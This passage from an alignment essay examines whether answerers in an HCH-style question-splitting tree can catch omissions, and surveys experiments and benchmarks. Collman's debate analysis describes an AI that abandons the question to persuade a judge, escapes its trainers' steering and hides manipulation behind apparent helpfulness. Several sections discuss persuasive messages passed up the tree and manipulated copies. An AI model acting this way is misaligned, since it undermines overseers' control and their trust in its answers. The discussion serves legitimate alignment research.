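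The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they tended to believe what they read. Even for claims that the experts had written to be false, the average estimate was usually above 50%. To counter this, the best rule at depth 2 used the first percentile of the estimates, which in practice means the estimate of the most sceptical judge. An average argument received about 32 judgments at that depth, and a single low enough estimate could get it rejected. This is much like a root that acts on a flag from any single answerer, and it had the expected drawback of rejecting true claims, in this case more than half of them.

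Ought examined the errors under a more moderate rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, it found that judges had "overlooked the absence of key evidence". One such claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular. The excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation stated the gap.

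So the study found failures to notice something missing, although Ought had designed it to catch bad steps. The judges also had an advantage over Ana's answerers, because the claim stated what the evidence had to show and they could check it phrase by phrase. The question "Which option is medically safer?" doesn't mention anything the root left out. If people overlook a gap when the claim describes what should fill it, they are unlikely to do better without that help. The sample is small, though, and Ought's staff assigned the causes after the fact.

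Other errors in the study resemble the harder omissions in Ana's case. Judges accepted the claim that a film was about high-school activists because quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from other remarks in the review, such as that one of them had finished college. Ought expresses this with two probabilities. A judge who saw only the short quotation q would give the claim S a probability P(S | q) > 0.6, but a judge who also saw the full text t would give it P(S | q, t) < 0.1. The opposing expert had read the full review, but often could not fit the correction into 200 characters. In Ana's case, page 9 similarly changes what a reader would conclude from the son's letter.

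The judges rejected twelve true claims, six of which had indirect evidence. One review described a film's heroine putting up with a smoking pickup truck, a stranger who spoils the plot of her book and an old racist at the nursing home where she works. No single sentence showed what the reviewer thought of the film, but the paragraph as a whole was favourable. This is the factual counterpart of a combined consideration. Longer slices would help, as would larger trees if somebody lower down kept the relevant sentences together.

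Ought lists several reasons for caution. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote its supporting argument and worked for Ought. Some judges at depth 2 had more text than those at depth 1, and some participants judged several steps of the same argument.

### A pessimistic reading and Ought's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that these results were predictable, in a piece he called a rant, noting that his considered opinions were usually kinder. In his view, people who have worked in companies already know that humans split intellectual work badly. Firms have a strong financial incentive to do it well, he argued, but they struggle even when employees are honest and want to help, because good coordination is scarce. He took the Relay experiment as confirmation. A player had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and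 that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the puzzle alone.

His example of a contract is closer to the problem of omissions. A business owner knows what the deal is for and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who knows both to write a better contract than the two of them together. Neither can simply ask the other for the missing piece, because the owner doesn't know which facts have legal consequences and the lawyer doesn't know which facts exist. The root and the answerers in Ana's case are in a similar position, but they exchange far fewer words than an owner and a lawyer would.

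He also doubted that warnings from answerers lower in the tree would help. In the discussion of his piece, he imagined an answerer deep in the tree who ignores the subquestion and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, each asker passes it up, whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones most likely to be repeated would reach the root.

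Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, objected to the form of the criticism. In his collected forum comments, he wrote that such rants deliberately state a "one-sided, probably somewhat mistaken position" and leave other people to correct the errors, though he accepted that they can move a discussion forward. Ought explained in its online question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2022), that when one of its early experiments failed, the team could not easily tell whether splitting had failed or whether the task was a poor test of it. It said its findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task".

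This mainly admits that the experiments were inconclusive rather than defending splitting, and the admission seems right about Relay. Ought had noted in 2018 that some players could not have solved the puzzles even without the time limit, so their failures are weak evidence about splitting. But Wentworth's case rests mainly on companies, and Relay's weaknesses as an experiment don't affect that part of it. Others in the discussion replied that copies of one AI model have two advantages over employees: they compete less with one another, and every copy can use a working method that took great effort to develop. Wentworth accepted the second point but thought that proposals should then make much more of it.

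A shared method could include an instruction to report anything that the question seems to leave out. It would have to cope with the fact that nothing determines how a moral question such as "Should Ana move?" splits into parts. In the kind of work that Ought went on to do, a definition can supply the parts, as in chess. In the AMA, Ought gives an example from Elicit, its AI research assistant. The question "Was this a double-blind study?" splits into whether the participants were blinded, which leads to questions about a placebo, and whether the researchers were.

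### Moral considerations in a case the model can read

Experiments with language models come closer to moral deliberation, but nearly all of them let the model read the whole case. They therefore measure how well a model recognises what matters when nothing is hidden. The root needs this skill to make the first split, but an answerer's task is slightly different because it doesn't see the whole case.

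*MoReBench* (2025), the largest of them, has 1,000 moral scenarios averaging 195 words each. In some, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to act by itself, for instance when it could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Most of the dilemmas come from two existing collections, and the rest come from sources such as the ethics literature and student debates.

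Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, almost two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote down what good reasoning about each scenario should include or avoid. Each scenario has at least 20 of these criteria, for a total of 23,018, and a second expert reviewed every list. Each criterion has to concern one specific point and has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). The experts also sorted the criteria into five categories, one of which, "Identifying", covers the relevant moral considerations and the assumptions behind the case.

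Another AI model then read the reasoning that each of 14 models wrote before its final answer, and checked it against the list. The researchers used 500 of the scenarios and kept the rest for later tests. The scores below are the percentage of criteria that the models' reasoning satisfied.

| Category | Share of all criteria | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% | 32.1% and 69.1% |
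| Clear reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% | 32.1% and 71.0% |
| Logical weighing of considerations | 24.2% | 47.9% | 26.9% and 65.1% |
| Helpful outcome | 16.1% | 50.1% | 27.0% and 71.1% |
| Harmless outcome | 7.9% | 81.1% | 72.0% and 85.5% |

The average scenario has 23 criteria, about nine of which concern identification, and the average model missed about four of those nine. In one case on AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not consider the patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest on identification, and the larger of two Qwen3 models scored highest.

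A root that missed four of nine considerations may often make a framing error, though many missed criteria probably would not change the verdict. The standard is also demanding. When experts wrote what they regarded as high-quality reasoning on 30 of the cases, in about 500 words each, their average overall score was 0.53 or 0.55 out of 1, depending on the group. That score is a weighted combination of all five categories, so it isn't directly comparable with the 52.7% for identification, but it shows that good human reasoning also leaves out a lot of what other experts would include.

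Longer reasoning also satisfies more criteria, which the researchers suggest is why smaller models often beat larger ones from the same developer. The larger model may take a point into account without writing it down. That wouldn't help in a tree, because an asker can use only what an answerer writes. However, a longer list may include irrelevant considerations, and each would be a false alarm if the answerer sent it up as a challenge. The benchmark rewards considerations that the experts listed and penalises specific mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often a model would object to a sound split.

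These models are from 2025, and the best current ones are far more capable in general. They may not be correspondingly better at identifying moral considerations, because scores on MoReBench had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, programming or broad knowledge, or with users' preferences (correlation coefficients between −0.25 and 0.22).

The scenarios bear mostly on expected considerations. Some criteria concern a particular fact, as a case-specific consideration does, but a fact in a 195-word scenario is seldom hard to find, and the scenario's writer probably included it because it matters. A fact on page 9 of a long file is harder to find, and its inclusion is less of a sign that it matters.

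### Finding the fact that matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Discerning What Matters*. They suspected that the usual moral scenarios make the task easier for the model, because an author has already removed everything irrelevant. They ran one experiment with twelve published scenarios and another with twelve new ones, adapted from unpublished stories. In the new set, they removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details.

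For each scenario, six language models and a group of lay people had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment, and say what further information would help. Almost 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each participant group, with the lay people's score set at zero.

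On the published scenarios, four models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than them on any task. GPT-4o had the highest score for relevant features, 0.33, so its answer would win about 58% of comparisons with a lay person's. On the new scenarios, no model did significantly better than the lay people at identifying relevant features, and three of the six did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from +0.14 to −0.35, or from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 −0.14.

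An answerer who has a pointer to Ana's file and opens page 9 still has to recognise that the promise matters. Kilov and colleagues' results suggest that the models of early 2025 were worse at this than their performance on tidy scenarios implied. The comparison with people somewhat favours the people, because the researchers showed the assessors only the best lay answer for each scenario, out of four to six in the first experiment, but used each model's first answer. They also can't say which change to the scenarios made the models do worse, since the new scenarios differed in novelty, wording and irrelevant detail all at once. Twelve professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and the assessors did not rate their answers significantly higher than the lay people's on any task.

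The models did better at saying what else they would want to know. Four of the six beat the lay people on the published scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Flash also beat them on the new ones, even though it was worse than they were at finding the relevant features already in the text. This combination would be useful in an answerer who sees only a slice, because it could ask whether Ana has agreed to move without having found anything in the medical record that raises the question. But assessors judged only which answer asked for better information, and they didn't know of a fact that the researchers had removed, so the task doesn't show whether a model would ask for the one thing that was missing.

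Kilov and colleagues remark that few studies test whether a model knows when it needs more information, and name work by Pyatkin and colleagues as a notable exception. That group's ClarifyDelphi, introduced in 2022, was an early system that asked for the missing context on which a moral verdict depended. It resembles an answerer with only a slice of the case more closely than the models in the larger tests do, because the decisive fact is absent from what it reads. Told only that a son wants to move his mother into a care home, such a system might ask whether she agrees, because that is an expected consideration, but it has no more reason than anyone else to ask about a promise that involved the son's debts.

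### Deleted lines and missing entries

A simpler skill is to compare two texts and say what one of them lacks. An answerer would need it to check the root's subquestions against a list of considerations that usually matter. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *AbsenceBench*, without any moral content. They removed about 10% of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and proposed software changes, then gave the model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list what was missing.

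Fourteen models were scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the deleted items and reports few that are still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the best average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. Both scored above 95% on the number sequences, but no model scored above 40% on the software changes.

The models found deleted lines much harder to detect than inserted ones. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of deleting some, the three models they tested had F1 scores near 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software. Deletions lowered performance by an average of 56.9%. Fu and colleagues think this is because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, since a model cannot attend to a line that is no longer there. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they put a visible marker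 wherever a line was missing, which supports this explanation. Extended reasoning raised scores by only 7.9%, even though the models used more words to reason than the documents contained.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for catching a first split that omits just one thing. But they had the complete original to compare against, so AbsenceBench doesn't test reasoning from a slice or moral judgment. Of the three kinds of omission, it is most relevant to expected considerations, and only once someone has listed them. An ordinary file-comparison program finds deleted lines without error, which suggests using a program for the part of the checking that needs only exact matching. Recognising that "What would Ana prefer?" covers the entry "the person's wishes" still takes judgment.

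*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies the explanation from AbsenceBench to a more practical setting, in which AI models check clinical notes for errors. A panel of judges reviewed reports of several kinds of error. It upheld 32.2% of the reports of a wrong dose and 24.6% of those of invented information, but only 6.1% of those of an omission. The study attributes the difference to how easily each claim can be checked, since a judge can cite a wrong dose in the note but has no text to cite for an omission.

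The same figures would also fit the explanation that most of the reported omissions were false alarms. So when an answerer suspects that the root forgot something, the suspicion is either usually wrong or hard to confirm even when it is right.

Marking the gap worked well in AbsenceBench, but it requires knowing where the gap is. In the clinical study, an automatic search rewrote the judge's instructions and found a substitute. The winning version made the judge go through a list, which replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with a check for each thing that ought to be present. For Ana, one item would be "Has anyone asked what the patient wants?" Such a list could include promises in general, as Ross's list of duties does, but in Ana's case the answer would still be on a page that the answerer might not have.

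Even a model that looks for the right item can misread its absence. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) presents a task in which a model must decide whether missing evidence justifies a firm "no" or leaves the answer unknown. Suppose an answerer searches Ana's accounts for payments towards her son's debts and finds none. If the accounts cover every year, she probably didn't pay from that source. If they begin after any such payment would have been made, the search can't show whether she paid, and an answerer who reports "no payments found" could make the root more confident in the wrong verdict.

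### Recovering the premises of a moral argument

The most recent of the moral tests gives models part of an argument and asks for the rest. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. In one version the model had to supply the conclusion from the premises, and in the other it had to supply the premises from the conclusion.

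Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, and all of them recovered premises better than conclusions. Much of the shortfall came from many models listing three to six conclusions when the researchers had only one in mind, or splitting a conclusion into two halves that the AI grader marked as wrong. Five newer models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the best prompt for each, chosen afterwards. Kierans and colleagues have no human results for comparison, and their grader agreed only moderately with a person.

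The most helpful prompt gave the number of premises to find. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on premises from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.52 to 0.68. No root can give an answerer the corresponding number for a moral question, because a root with the correct count of considerations could already detect that its own list was too short. Without the number, models tend to offer too many candidates. In a condition without the source text, Claude Opus 4.5 found 80% of the intended conclusions, but only 34% of the conclusions it offered were intended ones. If it reported suspected omissions upward in the same way, about two in three would be false alarms, although the strict grading somewhat overstates this rate.

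In most conditions the model could read the relevant passage, and sometimes the whole article. When the model had to find a conclusion, removing the passage hardly lowered its scores and often raised them. GPT-5.1, told which theory the argument concerned, improved from 0.54 to 0.68. The arguments are standard ones, and the models evidently knew them from training. This is encouraging for expected considerations, because an answerer that sees only a narrow slice needs knowledge that doesn't depend on the text in front of it. Such knowledge doesn't help with facts that exist only in one family's file. Kierans and colleagues say that almost nothing tests whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a new situation.

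### Removing a consideration at the root

None of these experiments removes a moral consideration from the first split of a tree and measures whether answerers lower down restore it. Ought's judges saw only slices of the material, and their questions weren't moral ones. The moral tests mostly show the model the whole case, and they don't require it to question how someone else divided the case.

A direct test would use case files for which independent readers agree on the verdict and on the considerations that decide it. For each file, the experimenters would write two versions of the first split, one sound and one that leaves out a deciding consideration. Answerers would see only their own slices and would not know which version they came from. The experimenters would count challenges in both conditions, since a high detection rate means little if answerers challenge sound splits just as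 often. They would also have to record separately whether a challenge named the missing consideration, whether it reached the root, and whether the root changed the question.

The experiment would need to report results separately for the three kinds of omission. For the promise on page 9, answerers without a pointer to the file see the same slices under both splits, so a difference in their challenge rate between the splits would show that the experimenters had let some clue through. With a pointer, the experiment could measure how often answerers open the page and recognise what it means.

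The number of cases an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose answerers challenge 40% of the faulty splits and 10% of the sound ones. An experiment with about 32 independent cases in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If hidden considerations raised the rate only from 10% to 15%, the experiment would need nearly 700 cases in each condition. That is far more than Ought's 49 arguments, but feasible with language models if someone prepares the files.

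## Answers that challenge the question

An answerer who suspects that the root has left something out can answer the question as written or use the reply to ask whether it was the right question, a device often called "question the question". A doctor does this when a patient wants the strongest painkiller and the doctor asks where the pain comes from. In the basic tree, an answerer can send only a reply upward, so any challenge has to fit inside it.

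### Four ways to reply

The answerer with Ana's medical record and the question "Which option is medically safer?" could challenge the question in four ways.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer with a caveat | The care home is medically safer, but I found nothing about what Ana wants or whether she can decide for herself. |
| Request for context | Does Ana have regular help at home? The comparison depends on it. |
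| Better question | Ask which option Ana would choose if she understood the medical risks of both. |
| Refusal | I can't recommend a move on the basis of a medical record. |

The caveat disrupts the root's work least, because the root still gets its answer. An answerer can also use a caveat to pass on a fact without fully understanding why it matters, for example that the same neighbour found Ana after both falls.

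A request for context makes sense when the answer depends on something outside the answerer's slice. For example, the care home may be much safer than living alone but only a little safer than living with daily visits, so the answerer needs to know which alternative is meant. The drawback is that asking adds another round of messages. Ought's taxonomy includes follow-up messages from an asker to an answerer, but nobody can store a person's state of mind and resume it later. A different person may therefore handle the follow-up and see only the workspace, so the first answerer should write down why the missing fact matters.

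If an answerer proposes a better question, the root can send it out immediately. But the answerer has to guess what the root is trying to decide. "Which option would Ana choose?" is a good suggestion if the root is advising her son, but useless if the root is compiling figures on falls.

An answerer who refuses gives the asker the least information. In the discussion of HCH, Vaniver suggested that a copy of Hugh could pass back the message "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me." That helps an asker who has split a mathematical problem into lemmas that nobody can prove. But the question about Ana's medical safety has an answer that the root needs, and an answerer who withholds it leaves the root to guess what is wrong.

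### What the instructions and the format allow

If the instruction is "answer what was asked", the answerer may give only the answer, request context that affects medical safety, or decline if the record has too little information. Ana's wishes don't affect which option is medically safer, so an answerer who follows the instruction strictly won't add a caveat about them or suggest a better question, though either could reveal the framing error.

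Ought's instruction, "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you", allows all four forms. Ought gave it while explaining why answerers should not be able to change distant parts of the tree directly. If an answerer can affect the tree only through the asker, the instruction describes its job clearly. But the answerer can follow it well only if it knows what the asker wants the answer for. The root could supply this in one sentence: "I am advising a son on whether to move his mother."

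The answer format can rule out a challenge even when the instruction invites one. Suppose the root asks "Is the care home medically safer?" and accepts only yes or no. If the home is safer, an honest answerer has to say yes, even if the question omits something important. Answering "no" would be false and wouldn't show the root that anything was missing. A third option, "wrong question", would let the answerer signal a problem, but the root would then have to find the omission without help.

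A useful challenge can be short. This reply is under 200 characters, about half the 400-character limit Ought considered: "The care home is medically safer. I found nothing about what Ana wants or whether she can decide for herself. The same neighbour found her after both falls, so check whether she has regular help."

### Why a helpful system might not answer

The alignment researcher Joe Collman thinks it is a mistake to call HCH a question-answerer. HCH takes in text and returns text, and the copies of a person inside it write whatever that person would think best. In his extreme example, someone knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", this person will reply "42", and a faithful HCH will also fail to answer the question because it shares the person's values.

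The more practical case is a badly chosen question. Suppose an accurate answer to our question would do some good, but an answer to the best available question would do a thousand times as much. Collman expects a well-aligned system to answer the better question. For instance, when Ana's son asks whether to move his mother, the most useful reply may be that he should talk to her first and remember what he promised. On this view, we should expect copies of a thoughtful person to challenge the question.

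Collman describes a drawback of this freedom in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. Debate is a proposed method of training AI in which two systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4, while Bob ignores the question and describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction. The judge has instructions to pick the best answer, but a judge who cares about consequences will want to know which choice does the most good. Bob can argue that rewarding him will encourage future systems to volunteer such information. The judge may then choose Bob despite knowing that the answer is 4.

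A sufficiently knowledgeable debater nearly always has something more valuable to say than the answer, so the question eventually stops affecting the reply. Bob could write "4, and by the way…", but if replies have a length limit, the answer takes up room he could use for something more important. Collman expects the change to happen gradually during training, with the system first clarifying questions, then adjusting and extending them, then adding other material, and finally ignoring them. By that stage its trainers can no longer steer it by asking different questions. They also lose a warning sign, because a reply that ignores the question could come from a helpful system or from one that is manipulating the judge.

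One commenter objected that if rewarding such replies is harmful, a rational judge would know this and wouldn't do it. Collman answered that a judge can accept the general rule and still believe the present case is an exception. Sometimes the judge will be right. If the building is on fire, a debater who says so deserves to beat one who answers a question about lunch. But the existence of justified exceptions makes it easier to pass off unjustified ones as justified.

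Collman was more than 99% confident that this is an issue for perfect play before human judges who care about consequences, but he called his thoughts on the practical implications more speculative. He expected less of a problem in formats where a judge sees only one small step, because the judge would probably read the conclusion that the rules should be set aside without the argument for it. Ana's answerers work under similar limits, so they would find it hard to persuade the root to drop its question for a bad reason, but also harder to convey a good one.

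### Would an obedient assistant be enough?

Collman's remarks about HCH responded to a proposal for protecting it from adversarial questions, which might lead some of the copies to change their goals and manipulate the people above them. The proposal's author replied that the first system doesn't need to correct our questions, because its job is to be a research assistant that helps people design a better system. For that purpose, it can work obediently on whatever they ask, even an obviously poor question, and the later system can deal with badly chosen questions.

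Collman agreed that such an assistant would be fine, but he had seen no argument that this method would produce one. The reason to trust HCH is that it imitates a person whose values we share. If we want it to answer a question that this person would set aside, we want it to stop imitating the person in that case, so we need another reason to trust its answer. He also doubted that "the task" has a clear definition. Rules restricting the output wouldn't change what the person wants, and someone convinced that only "42" could save the world would try to convey it in any way the rules allowed.

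The obedient assistant is particularly unsuited to moral questions. Its defender wanted HCH to decline political questions, because people reason badly about them, and accepted that HCH would then not help with moral and social progress for now. An obedient assistant is safest when its users can tell whether they have asked the right question. Ana's son can't, because he doesn't mention the promise and may not think it matters.

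### Answering first, then challenging

A compromise is to require an answer and allow a challenge after it. Collman's point about "4, and by the way…" is an objection to this rule if the answer and the challenge share one length limit, because they then compete for space. Separate limits, such as 200 characters for the answer and another 200 for anything the question seems to leave out, prevent this.

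The rule suits framing errors well because all three of Ana's subquestions have correct answers. The answerer can report that the care home is safer and also ask what Ana wants. The rule also restores the warning sign that Collman expected to lose, since an honest answerer who has an answer no longer has a good reason to leave it out.

If a question has a false premise, the answerer should reject the premise instead of answering. The root can keep this exception narrow by requiring the answerer to name the false claim.

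Under this rule, answerers still have reasons to influence the verdict. One who strongly believes Ana should stay at home might understate how much safer the care home is. A second answerer with the same record could catch this. A harder problem is that people tend to fill in empty boxes, so the root may receive a challenge to every sound split.

The compromise therefore seems workable when the questions are narrow and the answerers are only ordinarily persuasive. It would not protect against a system that could use a 200-character challenge to persuade the root to abandon its question for a bad reason. Restricting replies to yes or no would give more protection, and Collman thinks it would largely solve his problem in practice. But he warns that it could be unsafe "where the only safe answer is to point out some misunderstanding" in the question.

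### A court that rewords its questions

European courts have long dealt with answerers who change the question. A national court can refer questions about EU law to the EU's Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Court of Justice rules on the meaning or validity of the EU law, and the national court then decides the case.

Šadl and Wallerman (2019), in *'The referring court asks, in essence'*, describe how the Court routinely rephrases national courts' questions or departs from them. They compared the orders in which national courts asked their questions with the judgments that answered them, and found that rewording is a way of reaching decisions as well as a drafting habit. In their view, it mainly serves to neutralise conflicts and "Europeanise" disputes, and it shows how much power the Court has over the outcome.

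So an answerer who can reword questions can keep answering for decades without becoming irrelevant. The Court's limited jurisdiction probably helps, because a reworded question still has to concern EU law. A tree could set a similar limit by letting answerers propose any question about Ana's case but no others. The study also supports a milder version of Collman's worry, since the Court rewords questions for its own purposes.

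The Court of Justice of the European Union has two advantages over Ana's answerer. It sees the case file, so it can compare the question with the dispute behind it, and its *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals* (2016) explain what national courts should send so that it can give a useful reply. But Passalacqua and Costamagna, in *The law and facts of the preliminary reference procedure*, find that the procedure does little to guarantee effective participation by the individual parties, which increases the risk that the Court gets a partial or unbalanced account of the law and facts.

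The other advantage is that the ruling binds the court that asked. The law professor Morten Broberg notes that some early observers thought it bound no one else. By contrast, Ana's answerer sees only one part of the file, and the root can disregard its reply.

### How often language models ask

Language models often recognise that a question is unclear and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. When simply given the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

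Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition of ambiguity was a general tendency to say yes. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. This is a bad sign for an answerer with a medical record, because a page of relevant material can make a question look complete. However, the models were fairly old, and the best known were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

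*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a wider range of replies. It defines "abstention" as any reply that avoids a definitive answer, including a caveat, a request for details or a correction of the premise, so the term covers all four forms in the table. One example question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Averaged across 20 datasets, the best of the 20 models abstained in 71% of the cases where it should have. On one set of medical questions with missing details, abstention was close to zero.

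Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Abstention fell from 66% to 46% in one pair of models and from 71% to 43% in another. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a firm answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. An instruction describing when to abstain helped, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. This suggests telling Ana's answerer explicitly that its reply may challenge the question.

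Two other studies support the idea that models detect more than they report. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to say when a problem can't be solved. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) likewise detected missing information from a model's internal activity, and used this signal to decide when the model should ask for clarification. The signal identified incomplete turns of a conversation much better than chance, but across four models the final results were not reliably better than without it. Most of the remaining difficulty lay in how the models used the clarification they received.

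More recent models ask for clarification more often when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, but how often varies widely by model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 workplace tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used it at least once in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it, their first question came on average about halfway through the work.

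### When nothing stops the work

How often agents ask also depends on what kind of information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the goal, the context or the constraints (the rules about what the agent may do) from 48 computer tasks, or made them vague. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, the programs that manage what a model reads and which tools it can use. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed all the original constraints, even those it had not seen.

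Nobody replied to the agents' requests for clarification. To estimate what replies would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task.

| Information in the task | Finished | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
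| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually got stuck when the goal was missing, and many asked for help, but when the constraints were missing they finished as often as ever and never succeeded. If agents that asked for the missing constraints then succeeded at the usual 76.5% rate, a gain of 3.2 percentage points implies that they asked in only roughly 4% of runs. The same calculation gives a little over 30% when the goal was missing, assuming that the agents that asked had not already succeeded.

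A framing error resembles a missing constraint. Ana's answerer can complete the medical comparison without knowing about her wishes or the promise, so nothing prompts the answerer to challenge the question. The agents could not have known about some of the hidden rules, just as no answerer can infer the promise from the medical record, so their failure to ask is more informative than their failure to succeed.

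How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete task, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. The designers of a tree may therefore be able to get more challenges from the same model by changing the software around it.

Getting good challenges is harder. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question if the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable, and separately rewards asking only when the query is ambiguous. The method needs examples with known answers, so applying it to framing errors would require case files for which people agree on the verdict and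 on what the split left out.

### Why a false premise is easier to spot

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) defines a problem as underspecified if the known facts and rules do not determine the value the user wants. This definition helps to explain why omissions are so hard to notice. In the paper's simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. The answer is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ = 1 and x₀ is unknown, so the equation shows which fact to ask for.

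The researchers removed one necessary fact from each problem and asked models to choose the right question from a list. The best scores were above 90% on school mathematics but just under 50% on logic puzzles and planning. Scores on logic barely changed when the researchers counted only problems that the model could solve with the fact restored, so solving ability didn't explain the poor results there. On planning problems, models tended not to choose "not sure" when it was an option. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but they had more help than Ana's answerer gets, including a list that contained the right question.

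By this definition, "Which option is medically safer?" is not underspecified, because the medical record determines the answer. The missing facts belong to a different problem, whether Ana should move, and the answerer may not know that this is the root question. That problem also has no equation that would show which facts are missing.

A false premise is easier to spot because it gives the answerer a claim to check, but models often miss it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models' confidence in their answers distinguished the two halves little or no better than chance. Asking the models directly about the premise helped only slightly. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the premises of sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false premises an average of 0.84.

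Some models handle false premises much better than others. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices on 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model abstained on 30.9% and invented answers to the rest. Comparable small models invented answers at a rate at least 42 percentage points lower.

The way a question presents a falsehood also affects how accurately models answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood in five framings. The model made 18 errors when the question took the falsehood for granted, but one to four in each of the other framings. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B was right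 about 78.8% of false claims when the question presupposed nothing, and about 29.6% when the presupposition was strongest.

Given these results, the root should probably ask separately whether its split covers everything that matters, for example "I have assumed that only safety, cost and the family's situation matter. Is that right?" If it builds the assumption into another question, as in "Given that safety, cost and the family's situation are all that matters, which option is safer?", a model may simply accept it.

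Even then, the root has to limit false alarms. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) compared methods for making models reject false premises and found that improvements on faulty questions consistently came with worse results on sound ones. The main cause was a fact-checking step that often rejected premises because it could not verify them. An answerer with only a medical record can never verify that a list of considerations is complete, so by that standard it would object to every split. The root could instead ask answerers to object only when they can name a missing consideration, such as what Ana wants.

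## How a challenge travels from an answerer to the root

In the plain tree, a challenge moves up inside a reply, which only the asker directly above reads. That asker then replies to a different question, and the challenge travels further only if that reply also contains it.

Ana's three answerers report directly to the root, so a challenge from any of them has one step to travel. Suppose the medical question was large enough to divide again. The answerer who receives "Which option is medically safer?" asks a second how dangerous Ana's falls were, and the second asks a third how long she lay on the floor. The third replies, "About twenty minutes each time, until the same neighbour found her." The second was asked about danger, so they report, "Neither fall did lasting harm, but a longer wait could have." The first then tells the root, "The care home is safer, mainly because of the risk of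 falls." The second answerer had already left out the neighbour, although everyone answered the question they were asked.

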